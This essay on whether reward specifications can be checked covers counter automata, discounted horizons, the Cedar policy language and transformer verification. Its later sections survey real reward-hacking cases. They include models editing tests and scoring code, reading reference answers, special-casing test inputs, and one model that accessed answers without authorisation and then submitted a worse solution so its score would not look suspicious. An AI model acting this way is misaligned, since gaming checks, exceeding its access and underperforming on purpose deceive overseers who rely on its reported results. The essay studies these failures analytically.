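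Rewards for robots usually need subroutines with several exits. If each "take" calls a subroutine and each "return" ends it, the robot may be in different places when it puts a tool back, and each place needs its own exit because what the robot can do next depends on where it is. The learning method of Hahn and colleagues still runs with several exits, but their proof that it converges covers only cases where chance plays no part. In one test with several exits, an agent had to reach the centre of a 3-by-3 grid by a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards. A neural-network version of their method learned to do this, while a standard method failed.

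### Proven parts and guaranteed halting

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the idea of restriction to whole AI systems. They accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary system for alignment, so they propose that developers start from parts proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, and the construction of each one proves that it has the property. For rewards, the weighted sums of tested modules that Liu and colleagues use are one such combination.

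They also propose a filter, in which a judge function checks each output and, if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. The tool designers could use this with any reward program. A few lines of code would count the tools still out and set the reward to 0 if there are any. A robot that has kept a tool would then get no reward, even if a language model wrote the reward program and nobody can analyse it.

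The guarantee covers only what the filter checks. If the program inside never rewards honest robots, the filter won't change that. Somebody also has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

A judge can't assess an output that never arrives, so they want every AI system to be certain to halt. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words meets this condition, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps solves the problem. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), they also give a formula for penalising time:

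U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that grows until it exceeds every possible reward. The penalty is meant to guarantee halting, but it works only if the system is able to stop and is good at maximising U. This makes it weaker than a step counter, which stops the system whatever it has learned.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, because a checker can then try them all, but not if their length is unlimited. For example, two-counter rewards that take one step per event halt on every finite trace, yet basic questions about them are undecidable. Designers therefore have to limit input length as well as guarantee halting.

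Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a halting system is aligned may still be intractable, and that halting doesn't make a system aligned. For example, a robot that always stops after 1,000 steps may well still be holding a wrench when it stops.

### What Cedar's designers gave up

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies this kind of restriction in a widely used product. Programmers use it to write policies about who may do what in an application, such as "interns can't create task lists". A set of policies allows or denies each request, much as a reward specification assigns a reward to each trace.

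In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe the design of their policy language as balancing expressiveness against speed, safety and analysis. A compiler translates policies into formulas for a solver, which can determine whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. The translation is sound and complete, and the formulas belong to a decidable fragment. In their tests, translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average. AWS explains that if the analysis confirms a property, the property holds in every possible scenario, and that every violation the analysis reports is real.

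In return, Cedar's designers gave up general loops. Policies can multiply a number only by a constant, have only basic pattern matching for text, and can search only by testing whether something belongs to a set or a group. Rego, a rival language, allows recursive rules and richer text matching. Cutler and colleagues wrote policies for three example applications in both languages, and Cedar typically answered requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Cedar could express the policies for all three applications, although the authors simplified one by giving each code repository a single owner.

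The hardest part was avoiding statements about "every" object. In Cedar, groups can belong to other groups, but no group may belong to itself through a chain of memberships. A formula that begins "for every group" would express this rule directly, but such formulas make the translation undecidable. Since a policy refers to only finitely many objects, the compiler instead writes the rule separately for each of them, and Cutler and colleagues prove that covering only those objects is enough.

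The restriction still limits what people can add to Cedar. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to test whether all or any members of a set meet a condition. Cedar's maintainers accepted the proposal in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024, after finding that even a revised version couldn't be analysed. When apg (2024) proposed adding dates and times, another contributor objected that the solver would need "for every" formulas to ensure that all the dates in a set were valid. Both features would be useful, and neither looks dangerous. Designers of a restricted reward language should expect similar requests, and could lose their guarantees if they accept them without checking that the new features can be analysed.

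A decidable language also doesn't ensure that the software running it is correct. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that they wrote a simple model of Cedar's main components and proved theorems about it in Lean, a proof-checking language. Through this work they found four bugs in the component that checks policies for errors, including one that could have made it run forever. They wrote the production software separately in another language, Rust, and compared it with the model on millions of random inputs. This and other random testing found 21 more bugs, including one in an outside package for reading internet addresses.

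Rewards need the same two kinds of check. A proof about the one-counter tool reward doesn't cover a program that stores the counter in 8 bits.

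## Whether checking up to a finite horizon is enough

Designers who want to keep an expressive reward language can instead limit the number of steps they check. For example, an algorithm can always compute what a two-counter reward assigns during the first 1,000 steps. The dispute is whether such a limit, called a horizon, leaves out anything important.

### Episodes of fixed length

Bester and colleagues put no limit on the counters in their definition, but they train agents in episodes with a fixed maximum length. No counter can exceed this length times the largest amount that one transition can add. In an episode of 100 steps, for example, a counter that rises by at most 1 per step can't exceed 100. An automaton with two such counters and three working states, like the one for their mail and coffee task, then has at most 3 × 101 × 101, or 30,603, working configurations.

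Their learning algorithm relies on this cap. After each real step, it computes the reward the automaton would have given from every other combination of control state and counter values, and the agent learns from these imagined steps as well as the real one. Without a cap, there would be infinitely many combinations to compute.

With its counters capped, the automaton is an ordinary reward machine, so algorithms can answer all the basic questions about it. For example, one can check whether two such machines ever give different rewards within 100 steps by running them side by side. Their four counters have 101⁴, or about 104 million, joint values for each pair of control states. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns finite models of any size and the designers have fixed the size.

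The cap depends on the automaton making one move per step, because silent moves could raise a counter any number of times between two events.

### Discounting as a reason to stop

A fixed horizon ignores everything that happens later. Discounting provides a reason to ignore it, at least when the designers care about the agent's return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the most that an agent can earn after the first H steps is

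γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and H = 44, this comes to about 0.097. Rewards after step 44 therefore add at most 0.1 to a return that can be as high as 10.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, cut off the discounted sum of a reward machine in this way. The extension to two-counter rewards that follows is an original calculation, not a published result. It assumes one move per step and counters that rise by at most 1 each time:

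| Discount factor | Largest amount ignored | Horizon | Joint values of two counters | Joint values when comparing two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 | 2,025 | 4,100,625 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 917 | 842,724 | about 710 billion |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 13,809 | about 191 million | about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The second-to-last column gives figures per control state, and the last column gives figures per pair of control states. In the first row, for example, each counter can take 45 values, from 0 to 44, and the comparison involves four counters, so there are 45⁴ combinations.

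To compare two rewards, a checker works backwards from the horizon at step 44, where no reward remains and the difference is 0. One step earlier, it goes through every combination of control states and counter values. For each possible event, it subtracts the second reward from the first and adds γ times the value already computed for the next combination. It keeps the largest total, or 0 if every total is negative, since stopping there is also an option. It then moves back another step. A second pass with the two rewards swapped finds the largest difference in the other direction.

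With three kinds of event or none at each step, one pass for γ = 0.9 takes at most about 720 million additions for each pair of control states, which a laptop can do in seconds. The checker doesn't have to go through the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ traces one by one, because huge numbers of them lead to the same combination. For γ = 0.99, one pass takes up to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ additions and a few terabytes of memory, so it needs a computing cluster. The third row is infeasible for any method that stores the whole table.

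### Approximate and exact agreement

The checker computes D, the largest difference between the two rewards' returns on any trace of up to 44 steps. If D is at most 0.1, the returns differ by at most 0.2 on every trace, however long. If D is above 0.1, the checker can produce a trace on which they differ by more than 0.1. The checker always stops with a correct answer, so approximate agreement between two-counter rewards is decidable in this sense, although exact agreement is not.

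If the largest difference lies between 0.1 and 0.2, both answers are true and the checker may give either. No algorithm can remove this overlap completely. Suppose one reward gives 0.1 more than the other on the first step, then runs a two-counter program and gives another 1 if the program halts. The two rewards differ by more than 0.1 exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether the difference exceeds 0.1 would solve the halting problem.

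The checker avoids undecidability without predicting what the program will do. When γ is 0.9, the reward for halting adds less than a billionth to the return if the program in the hybrid reward halts after 200 steps, so whether it halts after that point makes almost no difference.

A similar gap between approximate and exact comparison exists for some machines without counters. In *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, Boker and Henzinger (2014) study finite automata that can process the same trace in several ways. The trace's value is the smallest discounted sum that these ways produce. Boker and Henzinger show how to replace any such automaton with a deterministic one that gives nearly the same values, for example by following its computations to a sufficient depth. Comparing deterministic automata takes polynomial time. The size of the deterministic automaton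 grows exponentially with the number of binary digits of precision, and it also grows as discounting gets weaker.

Exact comparison of the original automata is much harder. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, still list it as open in general. They trace much of the difficulty to deciding whether some infinite sequence made up of two given numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a target. They solve this smaller problem for discount factors of at least 1/2 and for factors of the form 1/n, but not for others, such as 2/5. Ordinary reward machines avoid the difficulty because they are deterministic.

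Whether approximate agreement is useful depends on how large the tolerance is compared with the maximum return. If two rewards differ by at most 0.2 on every trace, any policy's expected returns under them also differ by at most 0.2, so a policy that is optimal for one is at most 0.4 short of optimal for the other. That loss is small if the maximum return is 10, but the tool reward has a maximum return of 1, so its designers would want a smaller tolerance.

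### What an agent can learn from limited data

Yang and colleagues (2023) use the same idea to show which objectives are PAC-learnable. They call an objective computable if a program can read a trace and approximate the objective's value on it to any desired accuracy. The program can read only finitely many steps before it produces each approximation. They prove that, for any desired accuracy, an algorithm can compute a horizon that is long enough for every trace. The agent can then use an existing method to learn the objective truncated at that horizon, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the truncated objective is also nearly optimal for the original.

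This proves that discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable, which was previously unknown. The same argument covers discounted rewards computed by a two-counter automaton that makes one move per step, because running the automaton up to the horizon approximates the reward well enough. An agent can therefore learn a near-optimal policy for a reward function even if no algorithm can determine whether that function ever gives positive reward for a forbidden event.

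The guarantee is that learning takes a finite amount of data and computation, but that amount may be enormous. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out the usual requirement that learning be efficient. The general proof treats every history as a separate state, and an office with 108 positions and four actions has about 10¹¹⁶ possible histories of 44 steps. An agent that sees the automaton's state and counters has far fewer situations to distinguish.

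A specification in linear temporal logic (LTL) can be decidable but not PAC-learnable. Formulas such as "eventually reach the goal" and "never let the pole fall" correspond to finite automata that read infinite traces, so algorithms can answer the basic questions about these formulas. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a trace satisfies it.

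We can adapt their main example to the tool room. Suppose a cabinet has two handles. Each pull of one handle opens the cabinet with probability p, and each pull of the other jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot's objective is "eventually open the cabinet", but it doesn't know which handle is which.

Always pulling the correct handle succeeds with probability 1, however small p is. But during N practice pulls, the probability that the robot sees anything happen is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and the robot practises 10,000 times, this is about 1%, and the rest of the time the robot can only guess. More practice helps for this value of p, but for any amount of practice there is a smaller p that makes it almost useless. The objective "never jam the cabinet" has the same problem.

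To reduce the probability of a bad policy to δ, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) practice steps. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 steps if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on their version of the task, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the algorithms needed more steps to learn reliably as p fell.

Discounting makes this objective learnable by changing what counts as a good policy. Suppose opening the cabinet is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and p is one in a million. Pulling the correct handle forever then has an expected return of about 0.00001. A robot that pulls the wrong handle or does nothing is well within 0.1 of the best possible return, so it meets the PAC guarantee without learning anything.

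Decidability and learnability are therefore separate properties:

| Objective | Can an algorithm answer the basic questions? | Is it PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machine | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted two-counter reward, one move per step | No | Yes |
| "Eventually" or "never", without a time limit | Yes | No |
| A temporal-logic rule about the first 100 steps | Yes | Yes |

Designers can make "eventually open the cabinet" learnable by adding a deadline, such as 500 steps. A longer deadline needs more data. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes that, for one known PAC algorithm for temporal-logic goals, the required number of samples grows with the horizon. Knowing the smallest probability in the environment also helps. If the designers know that p is at least 0.01, they can work out how long the robot has to practise.

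### Learning without a known stopping point

An agent can still learn to satisfy objectives that use "eventually" and "never" if nobody needs to know when it has finished learning. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this by turning the objective into a reward machine. The agent maximises the machine's average reward per step over unlimited time by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, aims to be within 1/k of the best return, and accepts a 1/k² probability of failure. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the agent produces is optimal.

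*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for undiscounted objectives of the form "reach one of these states". Its algorithm tries 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on as values for the smallest probability in the environment. Eventually the value is low enough for the PAC guarantee to apply. The allowed error also shrinks, and once it is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within it must be optimal.

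In both cases, the round at which this happens depends on probabilities that the agent doesn't know. Designers can't tell from the current policy that learning has finished, so this kind of guarantee is little help to someone who has to approve a robot on a given date.

Choosing one large discount factor isn't a general substitute. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, a discounted objective gives a reward of γ^k for reaching the target at step k, and no translation of "reach the target" into discounted rewards always preserves even near-optimal policies. Suppose a robot can return its tools by a safe route that always works and takes 50 steps, or by a shortcut that takes five steps and works half the time. The safe route is better if the goal is to eventually return the tools. But with γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.005 and the shortcut 0.295. Raising γ to 0.99 would make the safe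 route worth more, but if that route were long enough, the shortcut would again be worth more.

### Rules that say "never"

Boker and Henzinger describe discounting as treating a possible future problem as less troubling than a current one. That may be a reasonable way to value delays, but the rule "never reward a robot that has kept a tool" doesn't become less important over time. Suppose a reward function first breaks this rule at step one million. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward adds about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ to the return. A check for approximate agreement would not detect the violation, but the people who need the tool lose just as much as if the robot had kept it on the first day.

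A discount factor closer to 1 gives late rewards more weight but makes the check much larger. For a reward at step one million to keep half its value, γ has to be about 0.9999993. With a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is then about 27 million steps, and comparing two-counter reward specifications involves about 5 × 10²⁹ joint counter values for each pair of control states.

Even a tiny difference in return can change which policy is best. With an 8-bit counter, the tool reward first rewards the robot wrongly at the 259th event, when the robot has kept 256 tools. If γ is 0.99, this error adds about 0.075 to the return, and the check with a horizon of 917 and a tolerance of 0.01 can find it. If γ is 0.9, it adds only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², and the check with a horizon of 44 misses it.

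On a job that needs 257 tools, a robot that returns them all gets its reward at the 515th event. With γ at 0.9, this reward is worth about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Under the faulty reward, keeping 256 tools is worth roughly 500 billion times as much, even though the faulty reward is close enough to the correct one to pass the check. Approximate agreement guarantees that the robot loses little return, but not that it behaves as the designers want.

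Delayed penalties have a similar weakness during training. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps after the action that caused it reduces the return by about 0.00004, so an immediate reward of 0.0001 outweighs it.

Designers can avoid this problem in their checks by testing "never" rules without a discount. A checker can use the same capped counters to look for a forbidden reward of any size within the horizon, and count one at step 900 the same as one at step 9. To rule out forbidden rewards beyond the horizon, designers need a proof that covers traces of every length, like the one for the one-counter tool reward.

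### When the robot runs longer than the check

A horizon that suits training may be far too short once the robot is in use. If the robot takes one step per second, a 917-step check covers about 15 minutes, but a year of operation is about 31.5 million steps. Designers can't compute a sufficient horizon from the size of the specifications, so they have to base it on how people will use the robot.

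Checking up to a finite horizon is sometimes enough. Suppose a robot could keep taking one tool every second. A 16-bit counter of tools taken would return to zero after about 18 hours, and a 32-bit counter after about 136 years. If the owners will scrap the robot after 20 years, the 32-bit counter's return to zero can't affect them. If the cabinet holds only three tools, neither counter can return to zero, and the designers can check every possible trace without choosing a time limit.

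Designers can also enforce the horizon by having the reward program stop after H steps and restart with its counters at zero. The checker has then covered every run, but resetting the counter while tools are out creates a new fault. If the robot has 40 tools out at the reset, it can take one more, return one and shut the cabinet, and the program will reward it even though 40 tools are still out. A safer rule is to treat running out of time as failure and reset the counter only after somebody has put all the tools back. Under that rule, the robot gets no reward for jobs that take longer than H steps, even if it does them correctly.

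Enforcement applies only while the reward program is running. After training, a robot may act on its learned policy without any reward. If every training episode ended by step 100, the robot got no direct feedback on what to do at step 10,000, and checking the reward program won't show what the robot will do then.

### When a finite check is too large

The calculations for two-counter rewards are manageable because each reward has a small table of rules and only a few counters. A learned reward model, often a transformer, may have billions of parameters. If its inputs are answers of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, which is finite but far too many to check one by one.

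A cleverer method might not have to try them all. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to decide whether a transformer encoder, which reads a whole input and produces a verdict, accepts at least one input. For a reward model, the corresponding question is whether at least one input earns a high score, and they note that asking for a score above a threshold doesn't change their results. Checking a rule can take the same form, for example "is there a trace in which the robot keeps a tool and still gets a high score?"

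In an idealised version with no limit on numerical precision, the question is undecidable. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Limiting the input's length makes it decidable, but still hard. It is NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure against the number of digits needed to write the limit. NEXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

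Real computers use a fixed number of bits for each value. Sälzer and colleagues prove that with this limit the question is also decidable, even for inputs of unlimited length, but can be NEXPTIME-hard. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case, even if P equals NP.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, build transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input is at least 2^(2^n) symbols long. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion symbols, and for n = 6 about 18 quintillion.

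An accepted input must contain a very long count, written row by row, with a number labelling each column. The transformer uses attention, its mechanism for looking up other parts of the input, to find the same column in the previous row and check that the new entry follows correctly. It needs to store only the rules for a single step, because the count itself is in the input. A reward model built this way could score every trace correctly up to an enormous length, and then give a high score to a longer trace in which a robot has kept a tool.

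Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. Algorithms for these problems need exponential memory in the worst case and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time.

Deployed reward models have a maximum input length, so a fault that needs an input of 4.3 billion symbols can't occur in a model that reads at most a million. Designers can rely on this horizon because it is part of the system, but they still have to search the inputs that fit. The hardness results concern the worst case, and a trained reward model may not contain such huge counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode them and may be easier to verify. They also report that tools for verifying simpler neural networks have improved substantially,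 but that verifying transformers is still largely infeasible. The transformer verification methods that Sälzer and colleagues survey are all incomplete, so they can fail to confirm a property that holds.

Checking a learned reward model only up to a finite horizon makes the problem decidable, but designers still can't finish the check in practice. They can still test the model, prove limited properties of it, or enforce a firm rule about kept tools with a filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose.

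## Whether real reward failures come from undecidability

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. AI developers and outside evaluators described many cases in 2025 and 2026, most of them involving language models that write code. If undecidability causes trouble in practice, it should be a cause of some of these cases.

### Would a perfect checker have helped?

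Imagine a perfect checker that settles every formal question about a reward, including the undecidable ones. No such checker can exist, but for each case we can ask whether it would have prevented the failure, and whether something weaker would have been enough. There are three possible answers:

- Short counterexample: the reward broke a rule that somebody had written down, or could have written down in a line or two, and a short trace shows it. A bounded search would have found the flaw, so nobody needed the perfect checker.
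- Unwritten intent: nobody had a formal statement of what the designers wanted, so the perfect checker would have had nothing to compare the reward with.
- Unbounded reasoning: a formal statement existed, but no search of practical length would have found the flaw. Only here would undecidability be to blame. The hybrid reward would be an example if its hidden program took trillions of steps to halt.

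The perfect checker also has to analyze the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward functions that reward the wrong thing from environment bugs that let an agent bypass the task, and notes that the two overlap.

### Tampering with the score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave recent models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some models raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the scorer's reference answer. METR had tried to make the tasks robust to cheating.

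Prompting the models against reward hacking did little to reduce it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's comparison of prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports its tests of the model, describes a similar case. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

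In both cases, the counterexample is short. The designers could have written the rule "no reward after the agent has changed the scoring code or read the answers". A trace with two events, "read answers" and "submit", violates it. A check on scores might have missed the Mythos case because the model had lowered its own score, but this rule concerns file access rather than scores.

The hard part is writing a labelling function that marks every way of reaching the answers as "read answers". A computer system offers many routes, and engineers may overlook some of them. Even a perfect checker would miss those routes if it worked from the same incomplete description of the environment.

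### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat by giving them impossible programming tasks. It takes tasks from the existing collections SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so that no ordinary program can pass both.

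The instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so a model that passed all the tests must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are simpler. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test inputs, redefined equality, or returned different outputs for the same input on different calls.

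Prompt wording mattered much more here than in METR's comparison. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. Giving models a way to report a faulty task and stop also reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

This case also involved short counterexamples. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the altered SWE-bench tests were impossible by running them on the original, correct solutions and dropping any task where the solution still passed. One run per task was enough to show that the reward contradicted the intended behaviour.

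A single failure on an input outside the tests is enough to show that code written to recognise the test inputs is wrong, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is right on every input. *SpecBench* (2026) looks for such failures on 30 systems-programming tasks by scoring each program on tests that the agent could see and on others that it couldn't. The visible scores substantially overstated how well the programs met their specifications, especially on longer tasks.

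Such flaws can be very quick to find. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, put typical programming mistakes into reward checkers for mathematics answers and for structured commands to software tools. One faulty checker accepted any answer in which the right number appeared first. A search then tried wrong answers from a fixed collection until the checker accepted one. It succeeded within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for commands, and within four tries in every trial. Stricter versions of the checkers never accepted a wrong answer in these trials.

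Ray had planted those mistakes, but also tested math-verify, a checker that people use in practice. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. That is a flaw only if the designers care about the marking, and a search can't determine whether they do.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

OpenAI found many such disputes when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers used to compare models. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

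| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests called a new function by a name that was not in the description, so a programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail by choosing a different name.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by a researcher's judgement marked 200 of its 731 tasks as broken, while engineers marked 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

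These audits mostly found cases of unwritten intent. The tests are formal, but the descriptions are prose written for people who could ask each other questions. A perfect checker could determine exactly which programs pass the tests, but not which of those the description ought to allow. In a few tasks, the description was precise enough to compare directly with the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions one that asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. Writing that requirement as a formula would have revealed the contradiction at once.

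Learned reward models can go wrong in ways that nobody thinks to rule out. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

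This is also a case of unwritten intent, because nobody had a rule about goblins before it happened. The perfect checker could have confirmed that mentioning goblins raised the score, but only if somebody had asked, and then comparing a few pairs of answers would have been enough to answer the question without it.

### A proof checker as the reward

The most revealing case involves a reward based on formal proof. In the programming language Dafny, programmers attach a contract to each piece of code, stating what must be true of its inputs and outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input.

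*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how a language model with 7 billion parameters learned to write Dafny code. The model received a reward of 1 for code that the verifier accepted and 0.1 for code that compiled but that the verifier could not prove correct. A filter set the reward to 0 if the model changed the contract or switched off the verifier. The average reward on 265 tasks that the model had not trained on rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

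Some of this improvement was illusory. One task, about packing cowbells, had a contract that required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote code that always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another task, the contract contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

This is another case of unwritten intent, because the contract failed to state what the task required. The verifier made no mistake, and undecidability was not the cause, since the verifier found a proof. For later experiments, the researchers had a language model rate how faithful and how revealing each contract was, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks.

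Some weak contracts can be found without knowing the intent. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows several for some input. The paper's tool first tries to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input must be equal. If it can't, it makes small changes to the program and looks for a version that still meets the contract but gives a different output.

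One of their example programs computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The contract only requires a result of at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also meets the contract, which proves that the contract is weak.

Whether a contract is strong is undecidable in general, because for any program P, the contract "on input n, the result is 0, or it is 1 and P halts within n steps" is strong exactly when P never halts. Yet Silva and colleagues obtained a checkable certificate of strength or weakness for all 3,910 contracts in their collection. The tool found 3,570 automatically, and the authors supplied the other 340. The contracts come from benchmarks of fairly small programs, and the authors left out programs whose input conditions the compiler could not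 test, so larger systems may be harder.

About 85% of the contracts were weak, meaning that they allowed more than one result. That isn't always a mistake, because some tasks have several acceptable answers. For example, the robot may return the tools to the tool room in any order. A strong contract allows only one result, but that result can be wrong, for example if it has exactly one rung too few. Designers therefore still have to judge whether a contract certified as strong requires the right result.

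### Why six cases can't rule out the third possibility

METR's tasks, Claude Mythos and the impossible tasks involved short counterexamples. OpenAI's audits, the goblins and the Dafny contracts mainly involved unwritten intent. None of the six cases needed unbounded reasoning.

Six cases are too few to show that such failures don't occur. Even if 39% of all reward failures needed unbounded reasoning, a random sample of six would still contain none about 5% of the time.

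The sample isn't random either, because METR looked for unusually high scores and read those attempts by hand. Where scores could not exceed 1, it had another model read the attempts and report suspicious ones. These methods find cheating that stands out in a single attempt, but they would miss a reward that looks normal for years and then fails.

Most cases of reward hacking also probably don't require unbounded reasoning to find, because an agent that exploits a reward has found the flaw with a limited amount of computation. The record of what it did is a counterexample no longer than the attempt. Designers who search with similar skill and effort before training have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw first, provided they know what to look for.

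Undecidability might cause harm that wouldn't appear in a list of agents caught cheating. This could happen when designers abandon a good reward because they can't find a proof, or when a system runs far longer than anyone tested it.

### Mistakes that survive a proof

A proof about a reward compares two formal objects, the reward and a written rule, so it can't reveal a mistake that both contain. In the proof for the tool reward, the automaton's counter c and the checker's number d both go down at each "return" event. If a faulty sensor reports a return whenever the robot touches the cabinet, both numbers are wrong by the same amount, so the proof that they are always equal still holds. The robot can then earn its reward while keeping every tool.

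This has happened in verified software. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system with a formal proof of correctness. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. When other researchers disabled the code that detects repeated requests, the program still passed verification.

Finding the right rule is difficult partly because we can't observe people's intentions directly. Großmann points out that "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have approved of. If nobody fixes the meaning in advance, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. The goblins are close to being an example, since OpenAI's wish to avoid them became clear only after they appeared.

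### How good does a proxy have to be?

Designers might hope that an imperfect reward is good enough as long as it points in roughly the right direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding that is. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent is trained on, with the true reward, which expresses what people want. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

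J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if, among the policies under consideration, switching from one to another can increase the proxy return while decreasing the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. In one, the two rewards rank all policies identically, so the proxy has no flaw that matters. In the other, one of the rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act at random.

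An example from the tool room shows why randomness matters. The proxy checks only whether the robot has returned all the tools, while the true reward also depends on their condition:

| What the robot does | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every tool undamaged | 1 | 1 |
| Returns every tool, some damaged | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the tools | 0 | 0 |
| Returns every tool undamaged 60% of the time and keeps them otherwise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

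Among the first three policies, the proxy never ranks a policy above one with a higher true reward. But it ranks the second policy above the fourth, while the true reward ranks the fourth above the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

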